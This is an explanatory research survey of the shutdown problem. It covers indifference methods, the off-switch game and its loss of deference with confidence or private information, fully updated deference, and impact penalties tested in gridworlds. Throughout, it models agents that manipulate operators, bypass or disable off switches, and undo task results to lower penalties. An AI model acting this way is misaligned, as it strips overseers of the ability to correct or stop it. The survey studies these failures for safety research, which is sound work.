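The formal criterion behind these indifference methods is that the agent should have no *instrumental control incentive* on the instruction. Indifference cuts the path that such an incentive needs, between the instruction and the agent's utility:

```
Ordinary objective
  early action → real request → shutdown → agent's reward

Indifferent objective
  early action → real request
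  imagined request → shutdown → agent's reward
  early action → agent's reward
```

An indifferent agent's score depends on an imagined request that it cannot affect. (Utility indifference fits this description only loosely, because conditioning on the button not being pressed also gives information about the coin.) But the agent's early action can still affect the real request. If an action earns reward by some other route, the agent will take it even if the action also changes what people ask for.

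*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the broader term *impact incentive* for any influence that the agent's objective leads it to have, whether as a means to utility or as a side effect. Indifference deals only with influence as a means, so an indifferent agent could still manipulate its operator as a side effect, which would be no better for the operator.

Carey and Everitt give an example in the appendix to *Human Control* in which both utility indifference and causal indifference fail. An operator is equally likely to want the agent to keep running or to stop. The agent first decides whether to manipulate the operator, and later whether to shut down. The operator always asks for what they want unless manipulated, in which case an operator who wants the agent to stop fails to say so half the time.

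When nobody has asked it to stop, the agent earns 1 point for running, plus a small bonus γ if it has manipulated the operator. Carey and Everitt do not explain where the bonus comes from in this example, but a chatbot, which they use as an illustration elsewhere in the paper, is one possible case. If its reward depends on how long people talk to it, an emotionally charged style may keep them talking and also make them less willing to end the conversation.

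The operator gets 1 unit of utility if the agent runs when they want it to, −3 if it runs when they want it to stop, and 0 if it shuts down. (The paper appears to have swapped two digits here. It prints 3*l* − 4, where *l* is 1 if the operator wants the agent to run and 0 otherwise, but only 4*l* − 3 gives the result it states.) If the agent manipulates the operator and then does as it is told, there are three possible cases:

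| Operator wants | Operator asks for | Probability | Agent | Operator's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Running | 1/2 | Runs | 1 |
| Stopping | Stopping | 1/4 | Stops | 0 |
| Stopping | Running | 1/4 | Runs | −3 |

The operator's expected utility is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−3) = −1/4. An agent that shut down immediately would give the operator 0, and one that left them alone and obeyed would give them 1/2.

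Under both kinds of indifference, the agent prefers to manipulate the operator for any positive bonus γ, however small. If γ is 0.1, a utility-indifferent agent considers only cases without a shutdown request, where manipulating the operator earns 1.1 points and leaving them alone earns 1. A causally indifferent agent also considers do(request), but there it obeys and scores 0 whether or not it manipulates the operator, so the 0.1 bonus still makes manipulation the better choice.

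This agent has no incentive to avoid shutdown. It would use the same emotionally charged style on an operator whose requests it could not influence, because it would receive the same bonus. It also obeys every request it receives. The harm occurs when its style keeps the operator from making a request they would otherwise have made.

To prove that indifference is safe, Carey and Everitt have to rule this out by assumption. Their "bridging assumption" is that if the agent is indifferent to the request, the operator will be *vigilant*, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than stopping it. This is reasonable where the agent's work doesn't affect the operator's judgement, but it is a poor fit for a system whose work consists of talking to the operator. Neither form of indifference makes the agent protect that judgement.

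### The conflict with sensible bets

Armstrong's deal and Taylor's bets raise the question of whether a better formula could keep indifference and still bet sensibly. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post, argues that none can. It sets out two conditions on an agent with a utility function U that is supposed to be indifferent to some event, such as a shutdown:

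- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected U.
- **Weak indifference.** If one action has higher expected U given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

The second condition says that the agent won't pay to change the event's probability. The proof needs only one example in which the two conditions conflict. Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to which wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he visits. He is also an eloquent pacifist who tries to persuade that country's king to surrender, so whichever country he visits will probably lose.

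| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane betting requires a bet on Southland, since 0.8 is greater than 0.1. But sending a Southland bet to Southland yields more whoever wins (0.0 against −0.1, and 1.0 against 0.9), so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer sending it there. With the courier in Southland, sane betting favours a bet on Northland. Sending a Northland bet to Northland again yields more whoever wins, so the agent's preferences are circular. The post shows how to build a similar case for any utility function that distinguishes between at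 least two outcomes.

Causal indifference avoids the circle but makes the agent bet badly. An agent that gives each country's victory a fixed weight of one half, whatever the courier does, values the two fee-free bets at 0.5 and the other two at 0.4. It therefore picks a fee-free bet, which is really worth 0.1, over a bet worth 0.8. Utility indifference also leads to bad bets, at worse odds. The post describes a bet in a sealed container that somebody will open long after the button has stopped mattering. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody pressed the button and destroys a million if somebody did. A paperclip-maximiser with Soares and colleagues' correction takes the bet, even if a press is almost certain.

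The algebra is correct, so a critic has to reject a premise or argue that the result does little harm. One commenter on the post suggested tossing a coin between the two bets worth 0.8, which would give each country an even chance of winning. The coin toss is a good answer in this war, but it does not remove the circle among the four original actions, and an agent will not always have a balanced pair of options.

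Another commenter objected to the betting condition with the example of an AI system whose task is to make people more intelligent. The system can run careful studies, or it can release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also rewrites people's values so that they never want to shut it down. Shutdown is very unlikely either way, and the virus scores higher on U, so the condition requires the system to prefer the virus. The objection seems logically correct to me, because two actions can make shutdown equally unlikely even though only one does so by tampering with the people in charge.

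 A condition that looked at causes as well as probabilities could tell them apart.

Others doubted the indifference condition. One commenter pointed out that shutdown can be evidence that things are going badly, and another thought that a corrigible agent should want to shut down if its users want it to. The reply was that such an agent still has a stake in what its users want. If it would otherwise prefer to keep running, it gains whenever they believe it is helpful, and misleading them into believing this can be easier than helping them.

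Another proposal was to have the agent care only about worlds in which its "on switch" stays on. That breaks the symmetry between the two countries, and so breaks the circle. The post's author replied that this agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will shut it down. The commenter was not much troubled by this, and did not want an AI system making contingency plans to secure good outcomes for itself after a shutdown anyway. The bad bets are a minor defect in an agent that nobody can bet against, but a serious one in an agent that manages money or deals with strangers who know how it was built.

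The author does not conclude that the shutdown problem is unsolvable, and recommends looking for agents that break one of the conditions in clear and limited ways. The commenter who described the virus proposed causal indifference with adjustable weights on its two terms as a candidate. The commenter noted that no utility function seems to represent this agent's choices, so it must be irrational in some way. No one had yet proved whether the agent would keep the same rule once it could modify itself.

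## Deference in the off-switch game and its loss with confidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts with an agent that, unlike an indifferent agent, is unsure of its goal. It wants whatever is best for a particular person but doesn't know exactly what that is, so it can learn from the person's decision to switch it off. Such an agent can have a positive reason to keep its off switch working, whereas an indifferent agent at best has no reason to disable it.

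*Deference* here means leaving a decision to the human when the agent could act without asking. The formal criterion is that the agent expects more utility from waiting for the human than from acting at once or switching itself off. The intended property is that people can stop the agent when it is about to make a mistake. But the agent calculates expected utility from its own beliefs, which may be the source of the mistake.

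### The game and the gain from waiting

A robot is considering one action, which is worth some amount U to a human. U may be negative. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act immediately and bypass the off switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off.

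The human knows what the action is worth to them and, if rational, permits it only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, or max(U, 0) for short. The robot knows only a probability distribution over U. If it doesn't wait, the best it can do is act when the expected value E[U] is positive and switch off when it is negative. The gain from waiting is the difference:

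Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, Δ is strictly positive, and waiting is the only optimal choice.

When E[U] is positive, the formula simplifies. The difference between max(U, 0) and U is zero if the action is good and the size of the harm if it is bad. So Δ = E[max(−U, 0)], which is the probability that the action is harmful times the average harm when it is. The gain from waiting is therefore the harm that the robot expects the human to prevent. This expected harm shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain that the action is good.

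Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's four inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to her ranges from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will approve with a 60 per cent chance, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more than booking without asking because it avoids the 40 per cent chance of a hotel she would dislike, where the average loss is 20.

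The robot gains from waiting only if the human's choice depends on U. If people pressed the switch at random and let the action through with a fixed probability *p*, waiting would be worth *p* × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues treats the human in roughly this way, and that this is why it led to indifference at best.

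The game is an instance of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a framework in which a human and a robot share a reward but only the human knows what it is. The robot does well by using the human's behaviour to work out what they value, then helping them achieve it. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) notes that more recent papers call such games "assistance games".

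### How fast the gain shrinks

A worked illustration, which is not from the paper, shows how quickly the gain from waiting disappears. Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, so it expects the action to be good but isn't certain. The expected harm is then

Δ = σ × φ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−1/σ) is the area under it to the left of −1/σ, which is also the probability that the action is harmful.

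| σ | σ × φ(1/σ) | Φ(−1/σ) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24197 | 0.15866 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.02700 | 0.02275 | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.00003346 | 0.00003167 | 0.0000018 |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the gain to about a twentieth. Halving it again to 0.25 cuts the gain by a further factor of more than 2,000.

A tiny gain is enough for a robot that believes the human never errs and that asking is free. Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. With probability 1 − ε they decide correctly, which is worth 1 + Δ on average. With probability ε they do the opposite, blocking the action if it is good and permitting it if it is bad, which is worth −Δ. Waiting is therefore worth

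(1 − ε)(1 + Δ) − εΔ = 1 + Δ − ε(1 + 2Δ)

Acting without asking is worth 1, so the robot stops waiting once ε is larger than Δ / (1 + 2Δ):

- For σ = 1, the limit is 0.0833 / 1.1666, or about 7 per cent.
- For σ = 0.5, it is 0.00425 / 1.0085, or about 0.4 per cent.
- For σ = 0.25, it is 0.0000018 / 1.0000036, or about 2 in a million.

Every human overseer makes at least two mistakes in a million decisions. The most confident of these three robots would therefore bypass any human overseer's off switch if it estimated human error rates realistically.

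The same numbers limit how much the robot will give up to ask the human. If the delay from waiting means a loss of 0.001 units, the first two robots still wait and the third does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the game's main results hold only if getting human feedback involves no loss.

### Overseers who make mistakes

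Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not assume that real people are perfectly rational. They describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on their own, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. To cover cases between the toddler and the ideal human, they model a person who permits the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The number β measures how erratic the person is. At β = 0.5, they let through an action worth 1 about 88 per cent of the time and an action worth 3 more than 99 per cent of the time. Most of their mistakes therefore concern actions that matter little either way. For normally distributed beliefs with mean μ, the gain from waiting becomes

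Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to permit the action as its value rises, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random, and the first is what it expects to gain because they depend on the action's value. Since the first term is multiplied by σ², which is small when the robot is confident, a confident robot benefits from waiting only if the human is very reliable.

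Wängberg and colleagues (2017) relaxed the off-switch game's assumption about how people err. Milli and colleagues (2017) found that a CIRL agent may ignore instructions from a less rational human, and argued that it sometimes should.

Neth uses the hotel example to show how small an error rate can make Rob stop asking. In Russell's version, Rob expects to gain 8 by asking and would keep asking until Alice's answers were wrong about 31 per cent of the time (8 / 26, by the same arithmetic as above). In Neth's version, Rob is more confident and thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, so an error rate of about 1.2 per cent is enough to make booking without asking the better choice.

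Rob might mishear Alice's answer, or Alice might lie, either strategically or because she is deceiving herself about what she wants. Hard-wiring Rob to assume that people never send misleading signals would give it a poor understanding of human psychology, which Neth thinks would handicap it in many real tasks.

Rob may still want to hear what Alice thinks. If her answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth 39.68. Hearing her answer and then deciding for itself is worth 40, the same as booking without asking, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. After a "no", Rob would think there was a 16 per cent chance that she wanted the hotel. Booking would still be worth about 2.8 on average, because she might like the hotel a lot but could only mildly dislike it. An incentive to learn what people want therefore does not guarantee an incentive to do what they say.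 Neth calls an agent that listens and then ignores the answer "cold comfort".

Neth also doubts that AI agents will always want to learn. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation, and the off-switch result depends on the same reasoning. Good's proof requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly on new evidence. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can prefer to avoid information, because evidence is sometimes misleading. Correct revision is also computationally intractable in general, and a sensible agent would accept that its own updating might go wrong. However small that doubt is, there is some situation in which the agent would be rational to refuse free information.

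A claim about "some situation" is weak by itself. A small risk of malfunction would hardly matter to the Rob that gains 8 units by asking, but it could easily outweigh a gain of two millionths of a unit. The objection is most serious for agents that are already confident, which are also most affected by human error and by any utility lost by asking.

### Private information on both sides

Bypassing the off switch can be the best plan even when nobody makes mistakes. In the original game, the robot knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. But people worry most about shutting down systems that are likely to see more than their users do. Garber and colleagues therefore let each player see something the other may not.

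In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the two, and it knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
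| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide from the version number alone. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the user refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when it has modern code. The user follows the same rule as before, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does better.

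The user here is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly the same goals, yet the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time. In one of the four cases, it runs legacy code on version 2.0, which loses 1 unit. The user would have stopped this if they had known what the assistant knew.

If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could permit exactly the two good combinations, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, or knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, then there is an optimal plan in which the assistant always defers. If the human knows nothing that the assistant doesn't, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant never defers.

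It would be natural to conclude that anything that narrows the gap in the human's favour makes the assistant defer more, but this is false. In a second version of the example, there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

In this example, giving the user more information makes the assistant defer less. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to wait every time. The user agrees only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 6/6. If the user sees the full version number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A code without asking and to wait only with type B. The user can then infer from being asked that the code is type B, and refuses only on version 1.0. This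 raises the expected payoff to 8/6, compared with at most 7/6 if the assistant still waited every time.

Improving communication can have the same effect if communication remains limited. The longer first version of the paper, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), reports cases where adding one message to the assistant's vocabulary changes its best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting.

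These plans need some coordination, because the user draws conclusions from being asked. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a user who infers nothing from the assistant's waiting. Giving this user more information can still make the assistant defer less, and it can also lower the payoff, so an assistant that controlled what the user saw might have a reason to show them less.

In the file example, the user has little to complain about, because the assistant's choices maximise the user's payoff and 7/4 is better than 1. The example still refutes the idea that shared goals and a rational human guarantee deference. The lack of deference matters because, as Garber and colleagues argue, a payoff function may capture only part of what people want. If the function is wrong, the assistant will follow the same plan without asking the person who might have noticed the error.

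### Fully updated deference

In the hotel and file examples, the agent has reasonable beliefs and bypasses people because it expects to do better without them. A deeper objection, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, concerns what happens as such an agent learns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised it against Russell's group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

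The argument is that an agent uncertain about human values has a reason to let people correct it, because they know something it doesn't. But it would do even better to keep observing them until it has learned everything it expects to learn. It then regards itself as fully updated. It may still be uncertain about human values, but it no longer expects human decisions to reduce that uncertainty, so it gains nothing by deferring.

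This is a problem because the agent may learn the wrong thing. What it learns depends on the possibilities it started with and on how it interprets the evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that has been programmed to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but is not quite sure which colour that is. This AI is uncertain about human values, as the off-switch game requires, and it might accept advice about colour. But if every possibility it considers involves paperclips, it cannot learn from a human's attempt to switch it off that the paperclips are the problem.

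An agent like this assigns zero probability to its action being harmful, so the expected harm and Δ are both zero. The theorem still holds because Δ is not negative, but the agent no longer strictly prefers to wait. Any chance of human error makes it prefer to act.

Misinterpreting the evidence can do the same damage. Suppose the robot in the earlier illustration starts with almost no idea of what its action is worth and learns by observing people. Each observation measures U with a random error of standard deviation 1. After *n* observations, the standard deviation of the robot's beliefs about U is about 1/√*n*, so it falls to 1 after one observation, 0.5 after four and 0.25 after sixteen.

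Suppose the robot misunderstands people in a way that makes every reading 2 units too high. If the action is worth −1, the robot's estimate will settle around 1. After sixteen observations, it has roughly the beliefs in the bottom row of the earlier table, and it will not wait for anyone who makes more than about 2 mistakes in a million. More observations only make it more confident. A human who saw that the action was harmful, and who was right 999 times in 1,000, would not get the chance to stop it.

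*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey's response to the off-switch game, gives scenarios in which a system loses its incentive to follow a shutdown instruction. A system that learns human values has this incentive as long as the instruction carries information about which actions are valuable. Carey shows that a programmer's error in the set of reward functions the system considers can remove the incentive. People want an off switch partly to protect against programmers' errors, so the switch can fail in a situation it is meant for.

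### A wrong model of the person giving orders

In the original off-switch game, the robot cannot influence what the human decides. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left manipulation for later work, but they expected the connection with the value of information to remove any incentive for the robot to mislead humans about their own preferences. Example 26 in Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* is a counterexample to a broader version of this expectation.

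An operator wants one of three equally likely options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the agent has to pick the right one. Before the operator reports their preference, the agent can manipulate them or leave them alone. If the agent leaves them alone, they report it accurately. Manipulation scrambles the report, and the agent can unscramble it only if it knows how it was scrambled.

There are two possible kinds of operator. With the first, manipulation moves the report up by one place, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. With the second, it moves the report up by two places. (The paper's text says that the second operator reports accurately regardless, but a figure caption says that manipulation changes their request "differently", and only a shift of two places fits the policies it gives.) An agent that expects the first kind subtracts one from whatever it hears. If it is dealing with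 the second kind, it is wrong every time:

| Operator wants | Operator reports after manipulation | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Manipulating the operator and unscrambling the report has an expected utility of more than 2/3 if the agent is right about the operator and −2/3 if it is wrong, which is worse than the 0 it could get by shutting down. An agent that leaves the operator alone and does as they ask gets 2/3 with either kind of operator.

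In this example, manipulation must bring some benefit other than accuracy, since unscrambling a report can't be more accurate than hearing the truth. A CIRL agent that is confident enough in its model of the operator will manipulate them to get that benefit. It also can't discover its mistake from the operator's reports, because each of the three is equally likely whichever kind of operator it faces.

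The obedient agent does well here because it doesn't need to know how manipulation affects people. A CIRL agent gives up that safety for a small expected improvement, which is the right choice given its beliefs. Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL agent is *shutdown aligned*, meaning it shuts down whenever carrying on would be worse, but only under demanding conditions. The agent must learn the human's values with certainty, be able to control its own shutdown and know everything relevant that the human has seen, and the human must never request shutdown needlessly.

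### Can a confident agent be left to act?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They write that a robot knows what it is supposed to do if it knows exactly what an action is worth to the human, and that if it also expects the human to decide badly, it should take steps to prevent that. On this view, the robot sensibly stops deferring once it has learned enough, as in the case of the car and the toddler.

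This reply is correct when the robot's confidence is justified. If the most confident robot in the illustration has accurate beliefs, only about 3 in 100,000 of its proposed actions are harmful. A human who misjudged one action in 1,000 would block about 100 good actions for every 3 harmful ones they stopped, so requiring the robot to defer would make that human worse off.

However, the robot that overestimates people's utility by 2 units reaches the same conclusion by the same calculation. Its overseers can't tell the two robots apart by how confident they are. They would want to be able to switch off the mistaken robot, but it has no more reason to let them than the accurate one has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent overconfident about utility will be difficult to correct. Neth illustrates the problem with Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently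 turns the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough that people would accept the trade-off, it goes ahead without asking, and nobody can reverse the result.

Carey's criticism did not lead people to abandon CIRL. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* responds to it by saying that every safety method fails if someone builds it wrongly, but grants that some methods are more fragile than others. I think the useful comparison is how much the designers have to get right. For a CIRL agent to defer, they need a sound prior over everything people might value and a sound model of how people behave. MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing Carey's article, argues for studying systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. It adds that simple ways of building such a module into a value learner have their own difficulties.

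A more constructive reply is to keep the agent's prior broad enough that the agent never rules out being wrong. Whether this works depends on how the designers do it.

A broad prior is not enough to preserve deference. Suppose one robot starts with a standard deviation of 10 and another with 1,000. After the sixteen observations in the earlier illustration, their standard deviations are 0.2499 and 0.2500, so they have almost exactly the same incentive to bypass the off switch.

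Designers could keep the agent uncertain by making it treat evidence as less reliable than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test this in a model where a designer builds a robot for an unknown customer, who can give it a rough indication of what they want. Making the robot overestimate the noise in that indication strengthens its incentive to wait, but the robot is most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from excess uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, because a robot that doesn't know what the customer wants also doesn't know which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that incentives for oversight are likely to be harder to create as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

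A more promising version keeps most of what the agent has learned but reserves a small probability for a serious mistake. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that its action is worth 1, and gives a 1 per cent chance to an error it can't detect that would make the action worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, and waiting for a reliable human is worth 0.99. The gain of 0.10 is larger than the gain for the least confident robot in the earlier table. The agent would keep waiting until the human's error rate passed 0.10 / 1.09, or about 9 per cent. Deference fell so quickly in the earlier illustration partly because a normal distribution gives almost no probability to large, unexpected losses.

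This answers the claim that a knowledgeable agent must stop deferring, but only while the agent keeps its 1 per cent doubt, and ordinary learning will reduce that doubt. If each new observation is twice as likely when the agent's model is sound as when it is flawed, ten of them reduce the 1 per cent to about 1 in 100,000. The agent would then stop waiting for anyone who made more than about 1 mistake in 10,000. The robot that misreads people also misreads the observations that reduce its doubt.

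The agent might become less certain if people objected strongly. A well-designed agent could treat a desperate attempt to switch it off, to which its model had given a very low probability, as evidence that the model had missed something. This helps only if people object before the agent acts, and an agent that expects to gain nothing by waiting may not give them time. How readily it attributes the attempt to an error in its model rather than to human error also depends on its prior.

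Designers could fix the reserved probability by hand and prevent the agent from revising it. They would then have to decide how likely a serious mistake is and how bad it would be, and too low a figure would bring back the original problem. The off-switch game was attractive because designers struggle to write down a correct reward function. Neth observes that specifying the correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard.

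## Impact penalties, offsetting and second agents

Designers who can't describe everything people value might instead ask an agent to change the world as little as possible. An *impact penalty* does this by subtracting from the task reward an amount that grows with the agent's effect on the world. An agent carrying a box across a room should then walk around a vase in its path, even though nobody mentioned vases.

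In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) introduce the aim of impact penalties with a problem they credit to Yudkowsky. An AI has to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate, and do nothing else. The task is far beyond current technology, so an AI that could do it would be very powerful. An impact penalty is an attempt to formalise "do nothing else".

An impact penalty is intended to keep an agent from doing serious harm while completing its task, but the formal criterion is only that the agent completes the task with a low penalty. To calculate the penalty, the designers must choose which alternative world to compare the real one with and how to measure the difference. Both choices create ways to lower the penalty without preventing harm.

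### Baselines and deviation measures

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each time step as

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state against which the penalty measures change. The deviation measure d gives the size of the change, and the weight β sets how much it counts. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions, which would prevent an agent from making an omelette because it would have to break eggs. With a penalty, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the broken eggs, while a slightly shorter walk across the room doesn't outweigh a broken vase.

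Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The **starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The **inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, with all its earlier actions unchanged.

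A simple deviation measure is *unreachability*, 1 − R(s; s′), where R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. R is 1 if the agent is already at y, 0 if it can never get there, and γᴺ if getting there takes N steps, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. (With γ = 1, R measures only whether the agent can reach y.) Any irreversible change receives the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase can break another 99 without further penalty.

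*Relative reachability* considers every state x that the agent might want to reach, not just the baseline. It averages how much harder each has become:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over S, the set of all states. Breaking more vases puts more states out of reach, so the penalty rises, but each extra vase can add less than the last. Suppose, in an example not from the paper, that a state is a list of which vases are broken, and that the agent can break vases but not mend them. One broken vase puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Two bring it to 0.75 and ten to 0.999, so the eleventh adds almost nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, but someone would then have to specify how much people value each state.

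Alexander Turner, whose theorem on power-seeking appeared earlier, and two co-authors proposed *attainable utility preservation*. It uses a set 𝓡 of auxiliary reward functions, which describe goals that the agent doesn't actually have. V_r(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if it switched to pursuing goal r:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) × Σ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

An agent that suddenly becomes better at many unrelated goals has probably gained power, so this penalty should discourage gaining power as well as breaking things.

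Relative reachability, as written above, counts only losses in the agent's abilities, while attainable utility counts both losses and gains. But either measure can use max(…, 0), which penalises only decreases, or the absolute value, which penalises all differences.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. In this illustration, whose numbers are not theirs, the agent earns 1 for saving the vase, then loses 0.3 for each of the next five steps in which the world differs from the inaction baseline. For simplicity, a vase that is back on the belt counts as no difference.

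| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the vase and keep it safe | 1 | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save the vase, then put it back after one step | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The agent takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back, and it breaks. This is *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes an effect to return the world to the baseline, even though that effect was the purpose of the task.

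A smaller penalty doesn't help, because it still counts an intact vase as damage relative to the world where the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. At *p* units per step, keeping the vase safe is worth 1 − 5*p* and putting it back is worth 1 − *p*. Keeping the vase safe is better than doing nothing if *p* is below 0.2, but putting it back is the best plan for any *p* between 0 and 1. If *p* is above 1, the agent does nothing and the vase breaks.

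The starting state would be a better baseline here, because the vase was intact at the start. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. In another of the paper's examples, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person has eaten it, the starting state can't be restored. An agent penalized for this change has an incentive to take the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

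### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in gridworlds, small simulated environments made of squares. Their agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. For each penalty, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best one. A score of 1 means the wanted behaviour, and 0 means the unwanted behaviour.

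In the sushi environment, the agent can reach a goal square equally fast whether or not it disturbs the sushi. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline brought the score down to 0, because the agent took the sushi away. Both inaction baselines gave nearly perfect scores. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline also caused no interference, but only because the agent couldn't get back to the starting state whatever it did. Its penalty was always 1, which gave it no reason to prefer one action to another.

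In the vase environment, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, while most penalties with the inaction baseline made the agent put the vase back and score 0. In both environments, the harmful behaviour came mainly from the penalty.

Penalties did help in a third environment, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, from which it can't be retrieved, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the side. The agent scored 0 without a penalty and nearly 1 with relative reachability or attainable utility, regardless of the baseline. It still scored 0 with unreachability, because it couldn't restore the exact baseline state after either push and so received the same maximum penalty for both.

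The fourth environment, which Turner and his co-authors designed, has an off switch that ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables it. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases in reachability or attainable utility, but not when it counted all differences. Disabling the switch lets the agent keep abilities it would lose under the baseline, and a penalty on decreases ignores this gain.

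Counting all differences has a drawback in the vase environment, where taking the vase off the belt also increases what the agent can reach. The penalty charges for this gain, and the agent puts the vase back to stop paying. These are the results with the inaction baseline:

| Measure | Vase | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, decreases only, γ = 1 | Keeps it safe | Disables it |
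| Relative reachability, decreases only, γ = 0.99 | Puts it back | Disables it |
| Relative reachability, all differences | Puts it back | Leaves it alone |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | Sometimes puts it back | Disables it |
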